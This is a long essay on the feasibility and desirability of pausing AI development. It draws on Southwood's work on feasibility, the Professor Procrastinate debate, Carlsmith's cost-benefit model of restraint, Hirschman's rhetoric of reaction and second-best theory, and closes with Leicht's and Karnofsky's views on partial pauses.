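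David Estlund reaches a similar conclusion without reducing the authority of justice. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), he imagines a man who says he has no duty to stop dumping his rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. The man's selfishness does not release him from the duty, and it is hard to see why the same selfishness in millions of people would release them. A demand can therefore be valid even when there is no realistic chance that people will meet it. If AI companies owe it to the public not to take large risks with everyone's lives, a confident forecast that they will go on taking them does not cancel the duty, though it still matters a great deal to anyone deciding how to protect the public.

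### "Ought implies feasible"

The man in Estlund's example could stop dumping his rubbish. The harder cases are those where an agent cannot do what we want to demand. According to the principle that "ought" implies "feasible", an agent ought to bring something about only if it is feasible for that agent to do so. Southwood thinks most of us are torn about this principle. Philip Pettit complains that theories which make infeasible demands "often seem like moral fantasies". But dropping every such demand seems too lenient, especially toward people who caused their own incapacity.

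Southwood considers the claim that justice requires Australia to close its offshore centres for asylum seekers this week. If a week is too short, some philosophers would keep the claim by weakening it to mean only that Australia will not be a just country until the centres close. Southwood replies that the weaker claim leaves out something important, that Australia is doing wrong and is open to criticism for it.

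His own proposal is that whether infeasibility matters depends on what people use a claim for. When we deliberate, we are trying to decide what to do, and an infeasible demand cannot settle that. A minister who asks on Monday what to do about the centres gets no help from "close them by Friday". When we criticise, we are holding someone to account, and an infeasible demand can still serve that purpose, so protesters could fairly make the same demand.

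Whether we need this distinction depends on the cases. Carey's explanation, that we blame people because acting well was once feasible for them, covers someone who borrows a rare first edition of Newton and burns it, so that he can no longer return it. But Southwood makes the stronger claim that people can be open to criticism for failing to do what was never feasible for them. That is hard to believe of an individual who did everything she could. It is easier to believe of a state, because a state's incapacity usually results from a long history of choices, though Carey's explanation covers that case too.

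Southwood also denies that the debate about feasibility is the debate about ideal theory under another name. Ideal theory concerns the inputs to a theory, the assumptions about how things are, and whether these may be unrealistic. The feasibility question concerns the outputs, the demands that the theorist ends up making. The two are independent, as examples about AI show:

| | Feasible demands only | Infeasible demands allowed |
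|---|---|---|
| **Unrealistic assumptions** | Rawls: assume full compliance, but propose only principles that people could live by | Imagine perfectly cooperative governments, then condemn real ones for not stopping all AI research overnight |
| **Realistic assumptions** | Describe governments as they are and propose an inspection scheme that they could run | Describe governments as they are and still hold that they ought to have a treaty in force by tomorrow |

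Someone who insists that every demand must be feasible can still accept ideal theory if its conclusions are conditional, about what people ought to do *if* things were different. Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility constraints for political theories*, likewise finds the criticism of ideal theory largely unjustified, but holds that theories meant to guide action must take feasibility seriously.

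### Professor Procrastinate

So far the obstacle has been other people or lack of time, but an agent's own future behaviour raises a separate difficulty. The best-known example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), which adapted a case of Holly Smith's. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The professor is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, the editor will find someone less suitable, who will write an adequate one. The worst outcome is that he accepts and never writes it. Nothing prevents him from writing the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off. Should he accept?

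*Actualists* answer no, because they judge an act by what would actually happen if the agent did it, and if the professor accepts, no review will appear. *Possibilists* answer yes, because they judge an act by whether it belongs to the best course of action open to the agent, and that course begins with accepting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) stresses that the two sides can agree about everything the professor is able to do. They disagree about whether his duties should depend on what he would freely choose to do later.

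Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they also hold that he ought to accept and then write, because that is the best of the longer courses of action open to him. So it seems that he ought to decline and also ought to accept. Their defence, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would be false that accepting leads to no review, so he would have no duty to decline. This defence requires them to reject the seemingly obvious principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) accepts their way of evaluating options, by what the agent would do after adopting them, but treats the further dispute over which set of options to compare as little more than verbal.

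Both views face harder objections when the stakes are raised. Possibilists hold that the professor ought to accept the review even knowing that he won't write it and that someone will die as a result. Actualists have trouble with a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, but who could easily kill nobody on either day. A simple actualist has to say that he ought to kill the one, which seems monstrous. Possibilists have a good reply to the objection against them. They say that the professor has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline *given that* he will not write. The two sides then give almost the same practical guidance to anyone who takes it as settled that he won't write. Probabilism offers another way out for people who think that the future is open and that there may be no fact yet about what he would freely do.

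A friend who knows the professor's habits should tell him to decline. Actualists take this as evidence that he ought to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replied with the case of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. Advice has consequences of its own, so the best advice is not always a true statement of what the person ought to do.

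The professor is in a different position from anyone who advises him or depends on him. Southwood argues that an editor may reasonably decide not to send him the book because he will not finish in time, but the professor would be doing something quite different if he declined it for that reason, even if declining were right. A distinction in Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) helps to explain this. An outcome can be uncertain yet impervious to your efforts, like a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a fatal illness whatever you do. It can also be certain yet depend on you, as when you have no doubt that you will marry your partner but still have to decide to. It makes sense to plan around what is impervious, so the editor, who cannot change the professor's habits, should plan around them. The professor's delay may be just as predictable to him, but it depends on his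 own choices, so he would be mistaken to treat it as something outside his control.

He should not ignore the prediction either. Hieronymi points out that good decisions often require predictions about oneself, such as whether one is likely to forget a password. Suppose that no resolution he makes tonight will get him to write next month. Then tonight's decision cannot prevent next month's delay, and on Holly Smith's later view (published under the name Holly Goldman), he is not now able to write the review in the sense that matters. He might still be able to change that, for instance by agreeing to a deadline he would be embarrassed to miss.

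A conditional pause by one AI company has the same structure. Suppose a company could promise one and keep its promise, but would in fact break it once a rival pulled ahead. A kept promise would be best. Making no promise would be second best, because legislators might pass a law instead. A broken promise would be worst, because legislators would have relied on it. Legislators are in the editor's position and should act on the forecast by passing the law. The chief executive is in the professor's position. If she says that promising would be pointless because the company would break its word, she is reporting what she intends to do. She can forecast only things outside her control, such as what a successor or a new owner would do.

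### Carlsmith's idealised case for restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the same two stages in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint", which means slowing or stopping the development of more powerful AI for the sake of safety. He first asks what would be worth doing in an idealised world where restraint binds every relevant developer, people start and stop it rationally, and it has almost no side effects beyond the delay itself. He then asks what is achievable.

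Even perfect restraint would have a downside. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and help to prevent wars and pandemics, each year without it means avoidable deaths and leaves civilisation exposed to dangers it might have escaped. Carlsmith puts an individual's background risk of death at 0.75% a year, or about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final) from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, delay would be worthwhile as long as each year of it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

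A simple version of the calculation shows where these figures come from. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, *d* the amount by which a year's wait lowers that chance, and *b* the background risk during the year. Building now succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting a year and then building succeeds with probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *p* + *d*). Waiting is better when

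*d* > *b*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *b*).

Suppose *p* is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. For an individual, with *b* at 0.75%, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. For civilisation, with *b* at 0.1%, the threshold is about 0.08 points. A higher starting risk lowers the threshold because there is less to lose by waiting.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a model of this kind, but counted only people alive today, and concluded that a slowdown of a few years at most would be worthwhile. He set the yearly risk of death at 2.5%, which in the example raises the threshold to about two points. Carlsmith thinks that rate is too high, though he has not fully traced why their estimates differ. He also regards leaving out future generations as a glaring moral omission. He expects that an idealised world would delay superintelligence for several years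 while researchers learned how to make it safe.

That conclusion depends on *d*, which nobody has measured. Carlsmith thinks it would be easy to gain about a percentage point of safety a year at first, while researchers did the easier work, but that gains would not stay this easy for decades. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposals because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much, which implies that *d* was then close to zero. On that assumption, a pause would not have been justified even with perfect coordination.

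Carlsmith also uses the model against some supporters of restraint, including those who favour it even if the risk is 1% or less and those who would keep it in place until there was something like a formal proof of safety. But a 1% risk can fall by at most one percentage point, and at a background risk of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would cancel out that gain. A pause should end when another year no longer adds enough safety, and this could happen while considerable danger remains.

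Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about national regulation in the world as it is, but much less so about international agreements. The main technical problem is that algorithms keep improving. By one estimate he cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, though AI systems that do research could speed it up. He concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining a pause for at least a few years, but that a pause lasting decades might fail.

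Ending a joint pause would also be difficult. A national regulator can examine a company's safety case in confidence, but an international inspector would have to see the secrets of the leading country's AI project before approving its next step, and might pass them to a rival. On balance, he thinks restraint is worth serious effort, but that drawbacks such as concentrated power could make particular versions of it a mistake.

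The idealised stage resembles the possibilist's question about the best course available, and the practical stage resembles the actualist's question about what would happen. One large difference is that Professor Procrastinate is a single person who can choose to write the review, while the idealised world contains many governments, none of which controls the others. Possibilists hold agents only to the best that they themselves can do, so even a possibilist would not tell the United States to act as if China were certain to cooperate. Carlsmith's finding about the idealised world is therefore a desirability claim and does not by itself give anyone a duty.

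### The case against starting from the ideal

Delay is the only real drawback of restraint in the idealised world. In the actual world, Carlsmith worries most that restraint would concentrate power in whoever enforced it and would give up ground to authoritarian states. The idealisation assumes both problems away, so showing that restraint would be good without them does little to settle whether to support it with them. The order of the argument can also mislead, because a reader who has already accepted that restraint is good in principle will tend to see a powerful enforcement agency as an obstacle to achieving it, when the agency may be a reason to oppose it. This is close to Mills's complaint, since the omitted facts are mostly about power. Carlsmith calls the idealisation "maybe dangerously" distant from practical reality and says that the most important questions lie outside it.

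What we idealise also affects the answer. Carlsmith admits that it is strange to imagine a civilisation wise enough to coordinate on AI that still faces our own civilisation's risk of war and engineered pandemics. If such a civilisation also dealt with those dangers, *b* would fall and a longer wait would make sense, but if biological weapons became easier to make during the pause, *b* would rise and the wait should be shorter. Getting part of the way to an ideal also may not be an improvement, a problem economists study as the theory of second best.

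Someone persuaded by these objections could follow Sen and compare the options on offer, such as an audit law, a three-year treaty with imperfect compliance and no restraint at all. But that comparison would still need estimates of how much safety a year of restraint adds and what is lost by it, and the idealised model is a reasonable way to work them out. The same calculation can then include the harms the model omitted. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the agency enforcing a treaty brought a 0.5% chance each year of a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as extinction. In the example above, *b* for civilisation would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, and to be worthwhile each year of restraint would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.08.

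## How do people confuse what they want with what can happen?

Carlsmith kept the value of a delay separate from the chance of getting one by working them out in separate stages. In ordinary argument people mix the two, and tend to think that a policy they dislike is impossible and one they want is coming. Southwood uses the example of a carbon-neutral economy to describe three errors that distort judgements of feasibility. All three are easy to make about pausing AI.

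### Three errors about feasibility

Judging something infeasible because it is unlikely is an example of what Southwood calls *conceptual confusion*. Suppose a commentator in late 2026 put the chance of a joint American and Chinese halt by 2028 at 2%, and concluded that the two governments could not halt. The forecast might be excellent, but in most of the cases where no halt happens, a government turned down one that it could have accepted. The mistake is most harmful when the person making it is one of the decision-makers. A senator who votes against a pause because she says it cannot pass is treating her own vote, which she controls, as an obstacle to passing it.

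*Normative contamination* means judging something infeasible because it seems wrong or not worth doing. An investor who believes that halting AI development would leave patients to die waiting for new drugs may say "we can't just stop" when they mean that we shouldn't. Max Hodak's objection that a ban on training would require a surveillance state can lead to the same mistake. It doesn't show that a ban couldn't work, since a government able to watch every data center would be unusually well placed to enforce one.

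*Substantive slippage* means rejecting a policy because one version of it is infeasible. In Southwood's example, people conclude that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible when they have grounds to conclude this only about one without higher petrol prices. In arguments about AI, people often judge every kind of pause by the case of one country pausing alone. "China would carry on regardless" is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a treaty meant to get China to stop too. People may also attack a permanent ban when the proposal is for a two-year one, or a halt to all AI research when the proposal is a limit on the largest training runs. Supporters make the opposite mistake when they point out that any company could pause tomorrow and then speak as if an enforced worldwide halt were nearly as easy.

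An objection to one version of a policy applies to the others only if they share the flaw. For example, if every version depended on tracking AI chips, and nobody could track them, that one objection would rule out all of them.

Southwood concludes that we should be wary of letting judgements of feasibility decide which options we consider at all. He thinks even social science, arguably the most reliable source of such judgements, is full of moral assumptions and questionable assumptions about what motivates people.

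### Why bad options look impossible

Psychologists have found something like normative contamination in judgements about everyday acts. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017), participants read short stories about someone with a problem, such as a driver whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. They then said whether it was possible for that person to take various steps, which were ordinary (taking a taxi), immoral (hijacking a car), irrational (selling the car for a ride) or physically impossible (levitating). Participants saw 144 possibilities in all. Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds for each answer, and the others had time to reflect.

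Both groups judged ordinary acts possible. Phillips writes in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* that rushed participants called immoral and irrational acts impossible almost 40% of the time, while participants who had time to reflect rarely did. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures for immoral acts alone, as many as half under time pressure and a quarter after reflection. The two accounts may describe different experiments, since the paper contains three. The difference between "rarely" and a quarter matters for politics because people there usually have longer to think than the 1.5 seconds given to rushed participants.

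Cushman thinks the habit of treating wrong acts as impossible is useful in private life, because admitting that such an act is possible might make it tempting. But the habit is bad for a legislature, which has to examine unattractive options in case the alternatives are worse.

Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the result in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's design before the researchers collected their data. A later study by Phillips's laboratory, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, found the effect again with 192 people and 240 acts. Rushed participants were more willing to call physically impossible acts possible, so time pressure had not simply made people more inclined to say no.

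The same study also found that how improbable an act seems can affect whether people think it is wrong. Another 584 people made moral judgments about the acts, such as whether each would be acceptable. In one story, a mother discovers that the birthday cake she baked for her son's class contains nuts, and one child is allergic. Finding a nut-free cake in the house would be unlikely but not wrong. Yet rushed participants were more likely than unhurried ones to judge improbable acts like this impermissible. If people judge policies the same way, someone who keeps hearing that a pause is far-fetched may come to feel that wanting one is wrong.

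Some of these answers probably shouldn't be taken literally. Young children often deny that improbable events can happen. Yet *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* cites evidence that children aged six to eight can easily picture such events but have trouble picturing truly impossible ones. Adults who call a policy impossible may likewise mean something weaker, such as that nobody does that sort of thing.

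Everyday acts are very different from treaties. Lindauer and Southwood came closer to treaties with their finding that people are more willing to call a costly thing feasible once someone spells out the costs. They explain that people confuse the question they were asked with another that their moral attitudes make more prominent. For example, people asked whether Congress *could* ban large training runs would answer whether it *should*. A pollster could test this for AI by asking half a sample the plain question and asking the other half the same question with an added sentence about lost investment and delayed medicines. If the effect carries over, more of the second group should say that Congress could do it, even if fewer of them want it to.

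### Why hoped-for outcomes look likely

Wishful thinking affects forecasts, and the best evidence that this happens to experts comes from Delphi studies. In these studies, a panel of experts estimates how likely various developments are, sees a summary of the panel's answers, and revises its estimates over further rounds. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six such studies. Compared with developments they felt neutral about, panellists gave higher probabilities to those they wanted and lower probabilities to those they did not want. The bias shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear.

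Repeated rounds of a Delphi survey are least likely to reduce desirability bias when everyone on the panel wants the same thing. A panel of safety campaigners could agree on an overestimate of the chance of a pause in AI development, and a panel of AI investors could agree on an underestimate. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions may suffer in such cases, and they propose a way to estimate the bias after the survey ends. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* considers how organisers can reduce it through the survey's design.

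Wishful thinking and disapproval both make a pause seem less likely to an opponent, because a policy she does not want looks improbable to her and a policy she thinks wrong looks impossible. Wishful thinking makes a pause seem more likely to a supporter. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about chips, inspectors and past treaties and still disagree about whether a pause can happen.

However, it is not always a mistake to think a policy more achievable because it is good. Brennan and Sayre-McCord argue in *Do Normative Facts Matter... to What is Feasible* (2020) that an option's moral merits can affect whether people manage to bring it about. They criticise the philosopher John Broome for treating those merits as irrelevant to feasibility in his writing on climate change. In their view, he underestimated the drawbacks of pursuing a less just option first because it requires no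 sacrifice.

An AI treaty that froze America's lead would require little of American companies, but the Chinese government would have an obvious reason to refuse it, and has already called the slowdown proposals a Cold War tactic. Fairer terms might burden American companies more and still be easier to agree on. Someone who argues that a treaty has a better chance because it is fair may be reasoning well, provided she can say whose decision the fairness would change.

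### Hirschman's three objections to reform

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman identified three objections that opponents of reform had repeatedly made since the French Revolution. *Reactionary rhetoric* reproduces his definitions. *Perversity* is the claim that a reform will worsen the condition it is meant to remedy, *futility* that it will fail to "make a dent", and *jeopardy* that it will endanger some earlier achievement. While writing the book, Hirschman noticed that reformers have a matching set of bad arguments. He gave these a separate chapter and returned to them in The American Prospect. The table's examples about a pause are illustrations.

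| Objection to reform | Example against a pause | Reformers' matching argument | Example for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perversity | Careful developers will stop and reckless ones will take the lead | Disaster is so close that we must act whatever the consequences | There is no time to worry about how the law might go wrong |
| Futility | Training will move abroad or into secret | History is on our side | Dangerous technologies always end up under international control |
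| Jeopardy | Enforcement will destroy the privacy that citizens have won | All good things go together | A pause will cost nothing, because safe AI will arrive just as soon |

The perversity, jeopardy and futility objections all concern what would happen after a government adopted a pause, so none of them shows that a government couldn't adopt one. The perversity objection is that a pause would backfire, and the jeopardy objection is about whether a pause is desirable. The futility objection is the easiest to mistake for a claim of infeasibility, because "it wouldn't work" can mean either that a law would change nothing or that nobody could pass it.

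Futility and perversity are hard to argue at the same time, because a reform that changes nothing cannot also make matters worse. In The New York Review of Books, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of American opponents of gun control, who say restrictions would both increase violence and have essentially no effect. Futility also conflicts with some kinds of jeopardy. If developers would evade a pause completely, the pause could not delay new medicines by ten years.

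A careful speaker can still argue that a policy is both futile and perverse by using a different measure for each claim. If one cautious company paused alone, it might barely affect the speed of AI development while handing the lead to a less cautious rival. The pause would then be futile as a way of slowing AI and perverse as a way of making it safer. A speaker who is unsure of the outcome can also say that a national ban has a 70% chance of achieving nothing and a 30% chance of doing harm. The speaker needs to state these probabilities, because otherwise a listener may treat both objections as certain.

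Either objection can also be correct. The Kellogg–Briand Pact did not stop its signatories from going to war. Sunstein's *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds that evidence sometimes supports the three objections, but that they are often speculative. Recognising a familiar objection therefore does not refute it, and Hirschman advised reformers to look out for the real dangers in their proposals.

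Hirschman also warned against looking too hard for perverse effects. When reformers in the United States proposed taking child support directly out of absent fathers' wages, someone circulated a long memorandum of things that might go wrong. Fathers might move to another state under a new identity, take jobs off the books, or press women to have abortions. Hirschman commented that imagining a perverse effect tells us very little about how often it will occur. Anyone can write a similar memorandum about a pause in AI development, listing secret laboratories, smuggled chips and researchers moving abroad, but each item needs an estimate of its likelihood and size.

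Hirschman thought the threat of imminent disaster was the easiest of the reformers' arguments to give up. Following the economist Gunnar Myrdal, he wrote that reformers should defend their policies as right and just rather than as a way to stave off "some imaginary disaster". This advice does not fit AI very well. Poverty relief is worth having even if no revolution threatens, but a pause in AI development has little point unless AI is dangerous, so its supporters have to argue about the danger. They can still give up the claim that the danger makes consequences irrelevant. Carlsmith, for example, weighs the benefits of each year of delay against its drawbacks, even when the risk of catastrophe in his calculation is 20%.

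People on the other side of the AI debate also often treat history's course as inevitable, saying that nobody can stop progress. This is a futility argument too, and it needs the same evidence.

Hirschman was most worried about the belief that good things never conflict. Reformers who are sure that nothing stands in the way of a reform can come to feel that nothing *should* stand in its way, and then resent any obstacle. For example, a campaigner who has convinced herself that inspections don't threaten anyone's liberty will probably be impatient with a civil-liberties lawyer who finds a clause that threatens it.

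### Who gains from the verdict

Some people also have a stake in what others believe about feasibility. AI companies and their investors gain if restraint looks impossible, because nobody can then reasonably blame them for not holding back, and legislators will not spend time on it. Campaigners gain if restraint looks achievable soon, since volunteers and donors prefer a cause that might win. But a company that is ahead might profit from a pause that froze its lead. It might also benefit from saying it would gladly stop if everyone else did, while expecting that they won't, because it would look responsible and could keep building.

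We learn less from a claim when the speaker has an interest in it, though that interest does not make the claim false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an enforceable pause is infeasible. There is a 0.9 probability that a company would call it infeasible if that were true, and a 0.8 probability if it were false. By Bayes' rule, hearing the company say so should raise the listener's estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Now suppose there is a 0.4 probability that a campaigner for a pause would admit it was infeasible if that were true, and a 0.05 probability if it were false. Hearing her admit it should raise the estimate to about 89%. The numbers are invented, but they show why statements against a speaker's interest deserve attention. For example, the people who drafted the treaty on superintelligence have admitted that the political will for its full version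 does not yet exist.

### Checks on a claim that a policy is infeasible

The most useful question is whether the speaker would welcome the policy if it were easy. Suppose China offered to join an AI pause tomorrow, and inspectors had a cheap, reliable way to find secret training runs. If a critic of the pause would still oppose it, her real objection is that the pause is undesirable, and better inspection technology will not change her mind. Her claim that a pause is infeasible may still be true, and it needs checking separately.

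A second question is who would stop under the pause she has in mind, for how long, and under what enforcement. If her reasons apply only to the United States acting alone, they don't count against a treaty. It also helps to state the costs, grant that they are large, and then ask again whether a pause is possible. Lindauer and Southwood's result suggests that some people will change their answer.

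Southwood's point about poverty provides another check. If eliminating poverty were infeasible, it would be out of place to decide to do it, and just as out of place to decide not to. So a minister who says that a pause is infeasible and then explains why the government decided against one is treating it as something the government could choose.

Supporters of a policy need a different check, because they are biased toward thinking it feasible. A campaigner who cites the Cold War nuclear treaties as evidence that a halt is feasible can ask whether she would accept them as evidence for the feasibility of a treaty she would hate, such as one giving two governments sole control of advanced AI. If not, she should explain why that treaty would be harder to negotiate than the one she wants.

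## Can pursuing a good policy leave things worse than not trying?

A campaigner could pass all of these checks and still do harm. Suppose she is right that a pause by every leading AI country would be good and that their governments could agree on one. Her campaign might still produce a law that stops development only in her own country, letting less careful developers take the lead. Or it might fail and provoke so much hostility that Congress repeals existing safety rules. Either result would be a *backfire*, meaning that pursuing a policy made its own goal harder to reach. The hostility would also be backlash, but a half-measure like the one-country law can do harm even if nobody opposes it. To estimate the danger of a half-measure, we need to know what legislators would drop from a bill and how the rest would work. To estimate the danger of backlash, we need evidence about how opponents,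 voters and officials react to an attempt.

### Why most of a good policy can be worse than none of it

Carrying out most of a good policy is not always the next best thing to carrying out all of it. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved this in 1956, and their result is known as the general theory of second best.

Suppose only one company in a country makes a certain chemical. If it makes Q tonnes, it can sell them for 10 − Q dollars each. A tonne costs 2 dollars to make and does 3 dollars of damage to a river, which the company doesn't pay for. Subtracting both costs from what the chemical is worth to its buyers leaves a net benefit of 5Q − Q²/2 dollars, which is highest at 5 tonnes. The company makes only 4, because without competitors it earns more by keeping the chemical scarce. The government could let in competitors, who would expand production until the price fell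 to their costs. It could also tax the pollution at 3 dollars a tonne.

| What the government does | Tonnes made | Net benefit in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 12 |
| Lets in competitors only | 8 | 8 |
| Taxes pollution only | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Does both | 5 | 12.5 |

Using both remedies is better than doing nothing, but using either one alone is worse than doing nothing. The monopoly had been limiting the pollution, so competition without a tax greatly increases the damage to the river. A tax without competition further reduces the supply of a product that was already too scarce.

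Lipsey and Lancaster's proof covers any goal that depends on several quantities that must be traded off against one another. Let F measure how good an outcome is and G describe the limits on what is achievable. At the best point, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every quantity i compared with a reference quantity n, where a subscript marks the effect of a small change in that quantity. This means that the rate at which we would willingly swap one quantity for another equals the rate at which we can. If something prevents this equality for one quantity, the best remaining arrangement usually departs from it for the others too, even where it is still attainable. Wiens (2019) stresses in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that this result holds for maximising anything, so it applies to political goals as well as markets.

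The theorem alone cannot determine whether correcting one market while others remain distorted will raise or lower welfare, so it does not show that partial policies are bad. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, calls the theorem a purely negative result. He and Lancaster never meant that governments should do nothing until they had worked out the best overall plan. In the example, competition combined with a pollution tax of 2.50 dollars, which is slightly too low, gives a net benefit of about 12.4 dollars, which is better than leaving the market alone.

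Half-measures are most dangerous when the parts of a policy affect one another's value. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the best achievable outcome may still be the one closest to the ideal if we describe outcomes by things that are good in themselves, contribute separately, and are always better in larger amounts. Some AI rules come close to contributing separately. For example, a duty to report accidents is useful whether or not a law also protects whistleblowers. But the value of a halt in the United States depends heavily on whether China halts too, because researchers and money can move and rivals can catch up. A halt in only one of the two countries could therefore bring much less than half the benefit of a joint halt, or do harm.

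Lipsey also argues that a policymaker who has no idea which direction is better should leave things as they are, because the benefit curve usually flattens as it approaches its peak. At 4 tonnes in the example, one more tonne would add 0.5 dollars of net benefit, while one fewer would lose 1.5. With even odds of guessing the right direction, any small change loses on average. An opponent of a pause could use this argument, but it assumes that doing nothing keeps conditions roughly the same. Without a pause, AI companies keep building more capable systems, so conditions change quickly.

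### Leicht's case that the wrong pause would pass

At the end of March 2026, a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-center bill, Leicht argued that a pause would probably turn into a harmful half-measure. He accepts that a government could stop AI development, because that development depends on huge data centers and a complicated supply chain. He addresses people who care only about catastrophic risk, so his argument doesn't rely on the value of new medicines or economic growth.

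The argument begins with the coalition that would have to pass the law. Support for a pause is strongest on the far left and the far right, among people who worry about jobs, the environment, the concentration of wealth or the power of technology companies. These groups had worked together to oppose federal attempts to override state AI laws, but they could do that without agreeing on what they wanted instead. To pass a pause, they would have to agree on its details, and nearly all of their other concerns have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does. Safety campaigners might get a ban on construction but lose the ban on chip exports, or get limits on releasing models but not on what companies develop for their own use.

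Elections would add to the pressure. Politicians would want a success before the presidential primaries, and negotiating a treaty takes far longer than passing a domestic ban. Leicht expects them to pass the ban and promise to deal with other countries later.

Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad. A single country that refused to join a later treaty could become the new centre of development, and it would have strong economic reasons to refuse. Voters in democracies would lose most of their influence over the technology. Leicht thinks the present situation is unusually fortunate because hardware shortages keep progress gradual, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. These advantages might be lost if development restarted elsewhere. He concludes that the pause most likely to pass would be worse for safety than no pause.

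Many supporters of a pause agree that a purely American one could do harm, which is why they want a treaty. They disagree with Leicht mainly about what the coalition would drop. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill does include an international measure, a ban on exporting advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable protections. Leicht replies that supply chains would move over time and that other countries could pool the chips they already have. The bill also shows only what its sponsors asked for before any bargaining.

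Supporters also argue that stopping a large and profitable industry is such a huge demand that Congress would probably agree to a pause only if its members had come to believe that AI might replace humanity. Members who believed that would want other countries to stop too. If support came mainly from anger at technology companies, supporters expect that national security officials would object to an American pause, and that the president would veto it or use it to start negotiations. This expectation is fragile because it requires the officials to be able to delay a popular law through years of diplomacy but unable to block it entirely.

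Supporters also say that a movement against AI is growing whatever safety campaigners do, so campaigners should join it and try to improve its demands. This is the supporters' best reply, because joining a coalition can make sense even if the law it is most likely to pass would be bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full international pause is worth 10 and an American-only pause is worth −5. Without safety campaigners, the coalition has a 10% chance of passing a pause, and any pause it passes has a 10% chance of being the full international one. The expected value is 0.1 × (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5) = −0.35.

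If safety campaigners join and mainly improve the bill, raising the chance of passing a pause to 12% and the chance that a passed pause is the full version to 30%, the expected result improves to −0.06. If they mainly help a bad bill to pass, tripling the chance of passing a pause to 30% but raising the chance of the full version only to 15%, the expected result falls to about −0.83. A campaigner deciding whether to join is more like Professor Procrastinate's editor than like the professor himself, because other people will decide how the work turns out.

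Leicht's own plan starts with transparency rules, adds independent audits, and then uses narrow laws to fix whatever problems the audits reveal. ChinaTalk's interview with him, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, also discusses his view that a coordinated slowdown might work where a pause would not. Supporters of a pause ask what a government following his plan should do if the audits showed that only a pause would be safe. Leicht thinks it is too early to know whether such drastic action will be necessary.

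### Which partial pauses might help

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered the same problem in 2023 in *We're Not Ready*. If everyone shared his views, the world would pause at once, and would also stop building the most useful AI hardware and stop improving algorithms. But he wasn't sure he should campaign for this, because the campaign might lead to only a partial pause.

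He worried that a policy could leave things worse in several ways. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. The rules might depend so much on developers' honesty that cautious people would leave the field and reckless ones would race ahead. Regulators might restrict the release of models but not their training. They might also ban large training runs while hardware and algorithms kept improving, so that development would jump forward when the ban ended.

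Such a leap could be large. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, halving the computing power needed every eight months, developers could get about eight times as much from the same chips when a two-year ban on large training runs ended. They might also have more and better chips by then. However, a ban would probably slow research on algorithms, because researchers test many of their ideas in training runs.

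Karnofsky also describes a partial pause that he thinks would probably be good. With broad public support, Congress would ban training runs larger than those used for the best existing models, intending to keep the ban until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risk. He would favour this law even if enforcement were weak at first, no treaty were in sight, and chips and algorithms kept improving.

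This is close to the American pause that Leicht fears, and he and Karnofsky disagree mostly about how other governments would respond. Karnofsky hopes the law would show them how serious the danger is and so make a treaty more likely, while Leicht expects some of them to compete for the departing companies. The reasons for the law could affect which of them is right. If Congress acted because scientists had persuaded it that AI was dangerous, Beijing might take the danger more seriously, but if Congress acted to protect jobs, Beijing would learn little about safety and might just see an opportunity. Karnofsky has very low confidence in his own judgement here.

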